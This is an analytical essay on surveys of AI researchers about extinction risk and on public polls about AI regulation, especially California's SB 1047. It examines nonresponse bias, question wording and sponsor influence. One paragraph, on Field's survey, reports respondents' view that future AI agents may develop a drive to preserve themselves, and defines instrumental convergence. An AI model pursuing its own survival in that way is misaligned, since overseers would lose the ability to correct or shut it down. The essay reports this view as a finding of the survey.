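In *FAQ*, a reply to critics, Grace defends the response rate as normal or better for this kind of survey. She cites an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median rate was 26 per cent, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10 per cent. The low rate is therefore not evidence that the team did a poor job, but the results may still be biased, as may those of other surveys with low response rates.

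Grace's other evidence narrows the range more. The invitation didn't mention risk, so most people could not easily have accepted or refused because of it, though the emails gave some clues by naming the organisers and linking to earlier surveys. In 2022 she tried different combinations of logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for warning about AI, and saw no systematic difference in response.

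People could also leave the survey after seeing questions they disliked. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he declined after reading the questions because many came from what he called an "AI-doomer" perspective. In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. If all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10 per cent, the share putting it at 10 per cent or more would fall from 38 per cent to 32.

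Of those who answered any question in the 2023 survey, 95 per cent reached the end, and on average 96 per cent of those who saw a question answered it. Only 73 per cent finished the 2022 survey. If everyone who left the long-run question blank that year was unworried, the 48 per cent figure would fall to 36. Grace replies to this objection with the 2023 figures, which don't answer it for the 2022 survey.

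The team also compared public information about samples of respondents and non-respondents. People working in industry were 61 per cent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66 per cent as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were less likely than average to take part. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, had suggested to Scientific American that such surveys attract junior people who get less email. But the well-cited researchers who answered were about as worried as everyone else, and academics and industry researchers gave the same median. Only researchers with long experience gave visibly different answers. Among people with 20 years or more in their field, 48 per cent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, compared with 58 per cent of all respondents.

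These comparisons can't rule out that worried researchers answered more often than others of the same age and job. Grace accepts that AI safety researchers probably did, and says a handful wrote in to check that interested colleagues had received their invitations. Her best argument is that respondents with no such motive, who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, also gave a median of 5 per cent for extinction or something similar. Only about 10 per cent of respondents had thought about it "a great deal". Even if all of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance, 31 per cent of the other respondents would still have done so.

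People who had thought more about the subject gave higher answers, with a median of 9 per cent. The gap looks very large in a table by Grace and colleagues, where 71 per cent of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 per cent chance, compared with 34 per cent of those who had thought little. These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall figure of 38 per cent, because they would mean that almost nobody who had thought a moderate amount gave such an answer.

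Another way to test the published result is to work out how much response rates must have differed to produce it. Suppose that only 10 per cent of the researchers invited in 2023 would have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance. For 38 per cent of respondents to say so, 57 per cent of these worried researchers must have answered and only 10 per cent of the rest. That is hard to believe, because the invitation didn't mention risk. If the true share were 20 per cent, the two response rates would be 29 and 12 per cent, which is somewhat implausible. If it were 30 per cent, they would be 19 and 13 per cent, a difference nobody would notice from the survey. The published share may well be several points too high, but selective response is unlikely to account for most of the reported concern.

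### The small groups behind the 2022 medians

The 2022 extinction figures are the easiest to ridicule, because only 149 people answered the first version of the question and 162 the second. Grace replies that her team assigns questions at random, so a smaller group is still a fair sample of all the respondents.

Random assignment explains the low answer counts in 2023, when the three versions of the extinction question got 1,321, 661 and 655 answers, which add up to 95 per cent of everyone who responded. It explains most of the shortfall in 2022, when AI Impacts put an extinction question to a random subset of the 738 participants. But about 200 people also left the 2022 survey before the end, and they weren't a random subset.

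The 2022 medians on extinction were rough because the groups were small, even though random assignment kept them from being biased. With 149 answers, a share near one half has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, compared with less than 3 for the 1,321 answers to the first version in 2023. The median for that version was 5 per cent in both years.

### Why the wording changes the answer

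In both 2022 and 2023, the median answer to the extinction question was 5 per cent when it asked about AI causing extinction in general and 10 per cent when it asked about extinction because people failed to control AI. These figures can't both be right, because the second outcome is one form of the first and so can't be more likely.

AI Impacts noted the difference between the two versions in its 2022 report and gave two possible reasons. One was chance, since different people answered each version. The other was the known tendency to find an event more likely after hearing a specific story about how it might happen. Rounded answers also exaggerate the difference. In 2023, 47 per cent of people who saw the first version answered 10 per cent or more, compared with 51 per cent for the second. That four-point gap could be due to chance, but it doubled the median.

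Other questions in the survey show bigger effects. Respondents in December 2024 expected machines to be able to do every task by 2042 but every occupation only by 2098. An occupation is presumably a bundle of tasks, and Grace and colleagues admit they don't know why the dates are so far apart. They also cite a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which college graduates who first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, put the risk of extinction from AI almost a million times lower than those asked in the ordinary way.

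If AI researchers reason like those graduates, a 5 per cent answer may mean only "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Grace doubts this, because somebody who meant one in a million would more naturally enter 0 or 1 than 5, and many respondents gave answers well above 5. She adds that, as far as she knows, nobody has replicated the lightning effect. The whole distribution is therefore unlikely to be a mistake about small numbers. But people who have hardly thought about a question may not have a probability in mind until someone asks for one. This also weakens her best argument about nonresponse, because the respondents least likely to have taken part out of concern are also the ones whose estimates deserve the least weight.

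The phrase "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" broadens the question beyond extinction, much as Bostrom's definition of existential risk does, but headline writers usually leave the phrase out. Grace concedes that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability people gave, and that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead. The January 2024 headlines therefore overstated researchers' answers, though the questionnaire itself was clear.

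*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how much the definition of a catastrophe matters. Over three rounds, 272 experts rated 24 risks and gave 18 of them more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Losses of over $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so this result is less alarming than it sounds next to the figures from AI Impacts.

Dietterich also objected that some questions required respondents to assume machines will one day outperform people at everything, which many researchers doubt. He is right about the long-run question, so its answers are probabilities that apply only if such machines arrive. The direct extinction questions did not require this assumption and got similar answers. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam who took part and regretted it, complained that nobody told respondents how extinction was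 supposed to happen. That is a fair criticism of the survey as risk analysis, though naming a mechanism might well have raised the answers, as the second version seems to have done.

### Whether machine learning authors can forecast extinction

Researchers who know how to train a neural network don't necessarily know how governments would respond to a dangerous one. Grace and her colleagues acknowledge in their paper that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. They note that specialists in other fields have often forecast badly, and they warn readers not to treat the figures as a reliable guide to the truth. The respondents also disagree so widely that most of them must be far off.

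Grace gives two reasons for surveying AI researchers anyway. The surveys show that some people who work on AI worry about extinction. People used to claim that none did, which would have been reassuring if true. She also thinks guesses are unavoidable, because a government deciding whether to regulate already relies on some view of the future. Dietterich would prefer to pay for careful research on each risk, and told Scientific American that he doubts most respondents analyse anything when they answer. Grace doesn't really disagree, since she wants the survey results to prompt that kind of research.

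A 2022 Forecasting Research Institute study by Karger and colleagues, which Grace's paper summarises, surveyed superforecasters (people who have done unusually well at predicting world events) as well as AI experts and specialists in existential risk. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. AI experts gave 3 per cent, and existential risk specialists 4.75 per cent. Part of the difference from AI Impacts' 5 per cent arises because the study asked only about literal extinction, and only up to 2100. But superforecasters and AI experts answered the same question and still differed by a factor of eight. Someone who trusts good forecasters more than machine learning authors therefore has a reason to put the risk below the AI Impacts figures.

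However, a good record on elections and wars may not carry over to a technology with no precedent. The institute now runs a panel that puts concrete questions to experts, experienced forecasters and the public, and measures their accuracy over time. In the spring of 2026 its questions included the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. The panel's near-term predictions can show whose judgement about AI is better, but nobody will be able to score a forecast of extinction.

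The median extinction estimate in an AI Impacts survey is fair evidence of what many AI researchers think, but it is poor evidence of how dangerous AI is, so campaigners are wrong to quote it as a measurement of the danger.

### The money behind the surveys

AI Impacts takes money from donors who want people to pay attention to existential risk. Scientific American named Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds as donors, and reported that some researchers suspected effective altruism had influenced how the questions were framed. The 2023 paper lists Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as its funders, and thanks Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark and William MacAskill, among others, for their help.

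Grace told the magazine that if the complaint was that her team were effective altruists, it was "probably hard to head off", though she supposed she could denounce the movement. On bias, she said that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people think.

In her later reply, she also argues that money for this sort of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. Much of what she raises for the survey goes to respondents to reduce nonresponse bias, and she writes that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing a bias and then feel obliged to the donors to bring it back.

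The second argument is good because a team that wanted only worried people to answer would not pay everyone $50. The first is weaker. Money may be easy to find because donors already like the subject, and a researcher who shares her funders' interests will pursue them without pressure. If the funding has an effect, it is most likely on the choice of topic. AI Impacts asks about extinction because it and its donors think extinction matters, and another organisation might have asked about privacy or labour rights instead.

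In 2023 the survey team also asked how much concern eleven possible developments deserved. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86 per cent of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, and the manipulation of public opinion came second. These results got much less attention than the 5 per cent extinction figure. The team and journalists share the blame for that.

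The team also registered its analysis plan for 2023 in advance and put the questions and anonymised data online, so even hostile researchers can rerun the analysis. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* has published both the 2016 and the 2023 surveys after peer review. None of this removes any bias in who answered.

### What other surveys find

If AI Impacts' questions or recruiting had produced the concern about extinction, other teams' surveys should find much less of it, and some do find less.

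In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote to 2,652 authors from the same two conferences and asked a similar long-run question (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). The median probability respondents gave for an extremely bad outcome was 2 per cent, less than half the figure AI Impacts found in its surveys before and after. The team had changed some of the wording, including the definition of advanced AI, so the lower figure could be due to the question or the respondents. Two members of the team had also worked on the 2016 AI Impacts survey.

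A 2022 survey of computational linguists, which Grace and colleagues cite, asked whether decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. It did not ask for probabilities. Of the 327 people who answered, 36 per cent agreed. The organisers had targeted more than 6,000 people, so the nonresponse problem was worse than in any AI Impacts survey. Still, about a third of respondents from a different group, answering a different question, took the possibility of catastrophe seriously.

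*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines the beliefs behind researchers' estimates of extinction risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 responded. They fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can always switch off and another that saw future systems as agents that may develop a drive to preserve themselves. The first group was less familiar with AI safety terms. Among all respondents, 63 per cent had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek the same things, such as their own survival.

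Field concludes that unfamiliarity helps to explain low concern, but the causation could as easily run the other way, since people who already find the danger far-fetched have no reason to read about it. His sample is also skewed towards safety researchers, because he invited some from a fellowship he belonged to. They made up about 9 per cent of respondents, too few to account for his main result, that 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In the same survey, 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, and either side in the public argument could cite them in support.

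The survey most often contrasted with those by AI Impacts comes from researchers at University College London who openly criticise AI Impacts. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking experts for the probability of extinction hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. In the summer of 2024 they wrote to 99,516 people who had published AI papers. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and only 3 per cent of respondents named existential risk. The researchers call this a corrective to AI safety's focus on "long-term, speculative risks".

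The finding is useful, but it doesn't contradict the AI Impacts figures. A researcher can put the chance of an AI disaster at 10 per cent and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. No single worry was common in the London survey. The largest category, malicious use, drew under 11 per cent of answers, while bias drew 4.5 per cent and privacy 4. The low figure for bias probably doesn't mean that AI researchers don't care about it. The survey also counted worries about alignment and control (4 per cent), advanced AI (2 per cent) and disempowerment (1 per cent) separately from existential risk. Even if these four categories didn't overlap, they would together make up only about a tenth of the answers, so extinction and related risks are still the chief concern of a minority.

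Nonresponse affects this survey even more. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts every survey that was started. Grace gives 4 per cent, which matches the 4,260 responses they analysed. Only 3,718 people answered the question about their greatest worry. If the bounds calculation is fair for the AI Impacts survey, it is also fair here, and it puts the share of all invited researchers who would name existential risk between 0.1 and 96 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment and acknowledge that their respondents are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

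Neither survey reveals much about the views of the people building the most powerful systems. More than three quarters of the London respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks its survey underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, who publish less than they used to. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit, with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. These interviews can't fill the gap, because Palisade found the participants through its own contacts and admits that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

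Researchers' opinions may also have changed since these surveys. In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35 per cent chose slower progress while 39 per cent chose faster. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The two surveys asked different questions, so the difference between their results isn't an exact measure of change. The newer survey also came after the Hugging Face incident and Amodei's essay, either of which could have changed researchers' minds.

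## Polls of the public and the effect of question wording

In August 2024, two organisations polled California voters about a week apart on the same AI safety bill, each with an online sample of about a thousand. One found 65 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against, while the other found 28 per cent in favour and 46 per cent against. Nonresponse affects polls of the public as well as surveys of researchers, but it can't explain this difference. Most of the difference probably came from what respondents read just before they answered.

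### How honest figures can mislead

A pollster can produce a misleading result from real answers. The crudest method is to put a few sentences of one-sided background before the question. Few people know much about any particular bill, so most respondents have little else to go on.

People also tend to accept a reasonable-sounding statement when it is the only one in front of them, which survey researchers call agreement bias. One poll gives an idea of its size. For *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked 1,202 adults whether new AI programs should have to pass tests before being used to decide on loans, jobs or medical cover. Respondents first read ten arguments, five on each side. Each argument for the tests convinced 77 to 84 per cent of them, but each argument against also convinced 59 to 69 per cent. For the first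 pair the figures were 83 and 60 per cent, so at least 43 per cent must have found both convincing. A pollster who had shown people only the opposing argument from that pair could have reported that six in ten Americans want the government to wait for clear evidence of a problem. When respondents had to choose, 79 per cent favoured the tests and 20 per cent opposed them.

The order of questions matters because an earlier question affects what people have in mind when they answer a later one. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling effort, asked Americans whether they preferred policies for developing AI as quickly as possible or policies that limited it. It then raised the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI and asked again. Support for developing AI quickly rose by 14 points to 33 per cent, while 50 per cent still wanted limits. A campaigner could accurately quote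 either set of results.

Many respondents form an opinion only when asked for one. In August 2024, pollsters for the AI Policy Institute's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* asked whether the bill's whistleblower protections should cover contractors as well as direct employees, and whether companies should be able to redact their published safety protocols. They found that 69 per cent wanted contractors covered and 51 per cent opposed redaction. Few respondents are likely to have considered either question before. Their answers are still informative, but they probably reflect a general preference for strictness with AI companies rather than a view about contractors.

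Finally, a large majority may support something that few of its members care about, and asking people how important an issue is doesn't show whether this is the case. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports on an autumn 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, as did majorities about limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. Respondents could call everything important because they didn't have to give anything up. A poll can only measure salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with others, if it makes them choose between issues.

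### Two sides poll on SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047 is the best case for studying the effect of question wording, because its supporters and opponents both commissioned polls. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill to cover only developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model. The American Prospect reported that no model then known was estimated to have cost that much. The developers covered would have had to draw up plans for preventing mass casualties or damage. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that ignored its own plan or fell short of the industry's best practice, if its model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. Opponents expected the bill to affect many others besides these developers. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* quotes the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li's warning that it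 would "cripple public sector and academic AI research", which relies on models that companies release openly.

Most of the polling came from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that Daniel Colson founded to press for policies against catastrophic risks from AI. It says that the field lacked an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion", and that it intends to be one. In its mission statement, it assumes that the public has valid concerns and wants regulation. It is therefore unlikely to look for evidence that people don't care, though this is no reason to suspect it of miscounting responses.

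The AI Policy Institute's first poll on the bill, *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), found 59 per cent of Californians in favour and 20 per cent against in July. Its early August poll found 65 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against, and 70 per cent agreed most with the supporters' arguments. A third poll by the institute later that month put support for the bill itself at 70 per cent, The American Prospect reported. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill, had commissioned a poll in May that found 77 per cent in favour.

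These results are not good evidence that the balance of opinion moved over the summer, even though support rose. Between July and early August opposition rose too, by five points, so the supporters' lead went only from 39 points to 40, a small change given that each poll had a margin of error of around five points. The share of people who were unsure fell from 22 per cent to about 10.

Adam Rosenblatt of the firm Bold Decision conducted the opposing poll, surveying 1,005 likely voters between 9 and 12 August. The California Chamber of Commerce publicised the results, and the survey is also referred to as "the Chamber of Commerce poll". *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), the memo on the poll, gives the full wording of five questions. The third wording in the table below comes from a September poll that AIPI designed with an opponent of the bill.

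| | AIPI, July | Bold Decision, August | Joint poll, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bill would do | Require safety tests, and make developers liable "if their models cause catastrophic harm and they did not take appropriate precautions" | Create a new state agency and "require small startup companies to potentially pay tens of millions of dollars in fines" | Require "implementing safety protocols, conducting audits, and certifying compliance", create a new state board and let the attorney general sue |
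| Case for | Future models may help with cyber attacks and biological weapons | None | Much the same as in July |
| Case against | Harm to innovation, "red tape", companies leaving, small and open-source developers suffering most | Companies leaving with "investment and jobs" | Power concentrating in the industry, harm to open-source AI and to safety research |
| Support | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| Oppose | 20% | 46% | 25% |
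| Unsure or neutral | 22% | 26% | 13% |

Rosenblatt's respondents read that small start-ups might face enormous fines, but nothing about safety, which was the purpose of the bill. The bill would not have covered a company that spent less than $100 million on training. The Chamber's spokesperson told The American Prospect that the question came directly from the bill's text, and pointed to its financial penalties. The bill did include penalties, but that doesn't explain why the question mentioned small start-ups.

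The earlier questions also pushed respondents towards this answer. According to Rosenblatt's memo, they had just read that AI might bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years, and 80 per cent had agreed that it was important for the state to lead the industry. They then read about a bill that would allegedly drive the industry away. The memo's summary also claims that voters "express great concern" that the bill would hamper innovation and lead to job losses, but none of the five published questions asked about this. The summary attributes to respondents a concern that they had read about in the preamble.

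Wiener called this the "most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen". Strictly speaking, a push poll is persuasion disguised as a poll, in which campaigners ring large numbers of voters to spread a claim and have little interest in the replies. Rosenblatt's survey did not fit that definition, since misinforming 1,005 people could not swing an electorate of millions. The Chamber hoped to persuade politicians with the results, and it got them into Politico's California newsletter shortly before the final votes on the bill, without at first publishing them in full. A Democratic strategist who was not involved in the bill told The American Prospect that, after such a question, it was surprising that only 46 per cent were opposed.

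The strategist thought AIPI's question was much fairer, and it was, because it gave both sides, but its wording still favoured the bill. Few people will object to holding a company liable if it causes a catastrophe after failing to take precautions, and the opponents' case included an accusation of "fear mongering" that may have made them sound unpleasant. But AIPI also left out the $100 million threshold, and mentioning it would probably have increased support for the bill.

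AIPI was less careful in its publicity than in its questionnaire. The AI Policy Institute's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* called the 59 per cent in support an "overwhelming majority". It added that support was "even higher" among Democrats, at 71 per cent, and independents, at 51 per cent, although the figure for independents was lower than the overall figure. The Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) repeated the word "overwhelming".

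The announcement also highlighted support for parts of the bill. In July, 74 per cent of respondents supported requiring "safety measures" to prevent hazardous capabilities, and 5 per cent opposed it. This question measured general approval of safety. Only 53 per cent supported the Frontier Model Division, the new office that would have overseen developers, and 34 per cent had no opinion.

### From 59 per cent to 47

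Ten questions after the first in the same July questionnaire, AI Policy Institute pollsters asked whether respondents' state legislators should vote for or against SB 1047. Forty-seven per cent said for, 15 per cent said against and 38 per cent weren't sure, although 59 per cent of the same sample had said they supported the bill. SB 1047 was never on a ballot, so the question didn't measure how respondents would have voted themselves.

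Support fell by 12 points, but opposition also fell, from 20 per cent to 15, and the share of people who weren't sure rose by 16 points. Among independents, the unsure share nearly doubled, from 25 per cent to 48.

There are at least two explanations. The first is that the earlier question described what the bill would require just before asking for an opinion, while the later one called it only "the AI regulation bill, Senate Bill 1047". Some people may have supported the safety tests and liability they had just read about without connecting them to the bill number. They can't have forgotten the debate, because the question just before the later one repeated the arguments for and against. The second explanation is that telling a legislator how to vote is a bigger step than saying that something sounds good. When the pollsters asked whether the governor should sign the bill, 52 per cent said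 yes and 34 per cent weren't sure, which falls between the other two results. Because everyone answered the same questions, apparently in the same order, the poll can't distinguish between these explanations, but either would mean that about a fifth of the bill's supporters held their opinion weakly.

Another July result suggests that many people were forming their opinions as they answered. Asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, 60 per cent chose "just right" and 25 per cent "not aggressive enough". The published results show no "not sure" answer for this question. Three questions earlier, 38 per cent hadn't known whether their representatives should vote for the bill, yet nearly all of them now gave a view on its severity. Leaving out the "not sure" option made some undecided people appear to approve of the bill.

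The poll also measured how much the bill mattered to voters, though AIPI didn't put this in its headline. Of the respondents, 38 per cent said their representative's support for the bill would make them more likely to vote for that person, 16 per cent said less likely, and 47 per cent said it would make no difference.

### The poll designed with an opponent

By September the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) was facing criticism of its earlier polls, so Colson wrote new questions with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. They polled 1,018 likely voters on 13 and 14 September and published the results in AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

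Support was 62 per cent and opposition 25, close to AIPI's own results, even though the description now mentioned audits, a state board and lawsuits, and Ball had helped to write the case against. This is strong evidence that AIPI's wording hadn't created the majority in July. The order of the arguments probably hadn't either, since opponents' arguments came last in July and supporters' came last in September.

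Ball and Colson then gave respondents a second set of arguments, including that long-term risks were a matter for the federal government, after which 54 per cent agreed more with the supporters and 28 per cent with the opponents. After respondents read who was on each side, the split was 48 to 33. The supporters' lead had shrunk from 37 points to 26 and then to 15. Support fell most among Democrats, from 68 per cent to 50, possibly because the list of critics included two well-known Democrats, Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed. Among Republicans, it fell from 53 per cent to 47.

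In the jointly designed poll, more Californians supported the bill than opposed it, in both parties and at every stage, but the margin did not stay large. The last result may be a better guide to how opinion would have settled if voters had followed the debate closely, because a public campaign consists largely of arguments and endorsements. But the questions differed slightly each time, and this may explain some of the fall. The later ones asked which side people agreed with, not whether they supported the bill.

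The joint poll also helps explain an apparent contradiction over who should regulate AI. In Rosenblatt's survey, 51 per cent thought AI policy was best handled at federal level and 25 per cent preferred the state. In the joint poll, 47 per cent wanted California to take the lead if Congress did not act, while 34 per cent wanted only the federal government to act. Someone who prefers a national law but doesn't expect to get one could give the federal answer to the first question and the Californian answer to the second.

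The legislature had passed the bill before the joint poll, by 49 votes to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate. Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, attributes Governor Gavin Newsom's veto on 29 September to his debts to wealthy friends in technology, in a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander may be right, but a popular bill is also easier to veto when nearly half the voters say that it wouldn't affect their vote.

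### Rethink Priorities' polls of 2023

Rethink Priorities, which published its results on the effective altruism movement's online forum, had already tried to measure how much of the public's reported concern came from question wording. In April 2023, weeks after the pause letter, YouGov tested three versions of a question about a pause and found support of 58 to 61 per cent and opposition of 19 to 23 per cent. Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 Americans a more neutral version. This version said that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, whereas one of YouGov's had said more than 1,000, and it mentioned that other technology leaders disagreed. Support was lower, at 51 per cent, and opposition was higher, at 25 per cent.

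A difference of seven to ten points is noticeable, though not enough to change which side was ahead. The counterargument may not have caused it. One of YouGov's versions also included a short statement of opposition, and 60 per cent of people still supported the pause. The samples came from different online panels, which could explain part of the gap.

Pollsters can get very different results even when their wording is nearly identical. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 55 per cent were in favour and 41 per cent against. Rethink Priorities asked almost the same question three months later and got 70 per cent and 21 per cent. But on whether AI would do more good or harm, Rethink Priorities, which has ties to effective altruism, found much less pessimism than Monmouth, a university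 with no stake in the matter. Among Rethink Priorities' respondents, 48 per cent expected more good than harm and 31 per cent expected more harm, compared with 9 and 41 per cent of Monmouth's. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which might have made respondents nervous, and Rethink Priorities had offered more answer options.

The results on extinction depended even more on the question. YouGov had asked how likely AI was to end the human race, without specifying a period, and 44 per cent answered very or somewhat likely. When Rethink Priorities specified a period, 9 per cent thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22 per cent within 50. When asked to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, 4 per cent chose AI and 42 per cent chose nuclear war.

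Rethink Priorities also asked how much people worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. About 72 per cent said they worried a little or not at all. YouGov had found in the same month that 46 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Both results could be accurate, because someone can be concerned about a danger when asked about it and otherwise never think about it. The researchers warned that figures like YouGov's might lead readers to believe wrongly that the public feels strongly about the issue.

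That year Rethink Priorities also tested the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, which compares the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and found that 59 per cent agreed and 26 per cent disagreed. Agree-or-disagree questions invite agreement bias, and the statement didn't mention any drawbacks. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a follow-up in which a new sample explained their answers. Of those who disagreed, 36 per cent said other problems mattered more (particularly climate change), 23 per cent didn't believe AI would cause extinction, and about 22 per cent said it wasn't a threat yet. Many objected only to the comparison with nuclear war, so the answers aren't a measure of opposition to AI regulation or fear of extinction.

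These polls describe opinion in 2023, so the 72 per cent figure is not current. In a Fox News poll in December 2025, 63 per cent of registered voters said they were extremely or very worried about AI, 7 points more than two years before.

### Sponsored and independent polls compared

Many of the polls in the news still come from organisations with a cause. One of the newest is by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, and Guardrails Action, an advocacy group for strong AI regulation. In October 2026, Common Dreams reported its results from more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Around 85 per cent were concerned about AI companies and technology executives spending money to influence the midterm elections, and about 60 to 65 per cent, depending on the state, agreed that AI could eventually pose a risk to humanity's survival. Groups outside AI safety also sponsor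 polls. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, whose members include actors, musicians and writers with jobs to protect.

The polling company's name doesn't reliably show who wrote the questions. YouGov fielded AIPI's first poll in 2023 and has also fielded polls for CBS News and the Carnegie Endowment. A better way to judge a poll's findings is to check whether organisations that want different answers, or have no preference, get similar results.

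Independent polls found views on the pace of AI similar to those in AIPI's polling. In AIPI's 2023 poll, according to Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* (2023), 72 per cent of voters preferred to slow AI down and 8 per cent to speed it up. The Associated Press and NORC found in autumn 2026 that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slowly. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reported that 6 in 10 thought it was too fast, 3 in 10 about right and 6 per cent too slow. The independent figures for those who thought AI was moving too fast are a little lower than AIPI's figure, but the questions differed slightly, and only a small minority in each poll wanted AI to move faster.

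People also put safety rules ahead of speed when the question names a drawback, which makes agreement bias a less likely explanation. In the Gallup survey described in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 80 per cent wanted to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred speed even if it meant fewer rules. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which works on keeping America ahead of its rivals in technology and had no obvious reason to want this result. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach and 2 in 10 favoured rapid progress, even though the question gave staying ahead of countries like China as the reason for speed. This is a harder test than the China prompt described earlier, which didn't make people weigh caution against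 staying ahead in a single question.

Support for testing AI before use has been unusually stable across question wordings. The Program for Public Consultation found 79 per cent in favour after showing people both sides' arguments. For its 2026 series in election battlegrounds, it dropped the arguments but kept a sentence about the purpose of the tests, and found 78 per cent in favour nationally. Support was 80 per cent in Iowa, with 19 per cent against, and 76 per cent in Ohio, with 23 per cent against (Program for Public Consultation, 2026). Both states were also in the Data for Progress poll, whose sponsors reported broad support for regulation there. The testing questions were about programs that decide insurance claims and job applications, however, so the answers don't show what respondents think about superintelligence.

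Polls without a sponsor that has a stake in the result also find general pessimism about AI. YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) asked whether AI's effects on society would be positive or negative, with a neutral option. Forty-nine per cent said negative and 26 per cent said positive. In 37 swing districts, the Cook Political Report found 64 per cent more concerned than excited about AI and 31 per cent more excited than concerned, according to Common Dreams' *Major Swing District Poll Shows Voters Loathe AI Giants*.

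Other results vary with the wording of the question. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause in advanced AI until it is proven safe. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few Americans want to stop AI altogether, and that most think the United States must develop it faster than China. "Until it is proven safe" makes a pause sound temporary and refusing one sound reckless, while "altogether" suggests a permanent stop. Many people could support the first and reject the second. Campaigners for a pause can therefore claim that the public wants caution, but not that it has accepted the drawbacks a pause might have.

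Opinion is even less settled on who should regulate AI. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 80 per cent of Americans favour a new federal agency to monitor AI. When Fox News gave voters a list of possible regulators in December 2025, 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. A month later, 63 per cent lacked confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly. People seem to support each proposal for oversight when asked about it alone.

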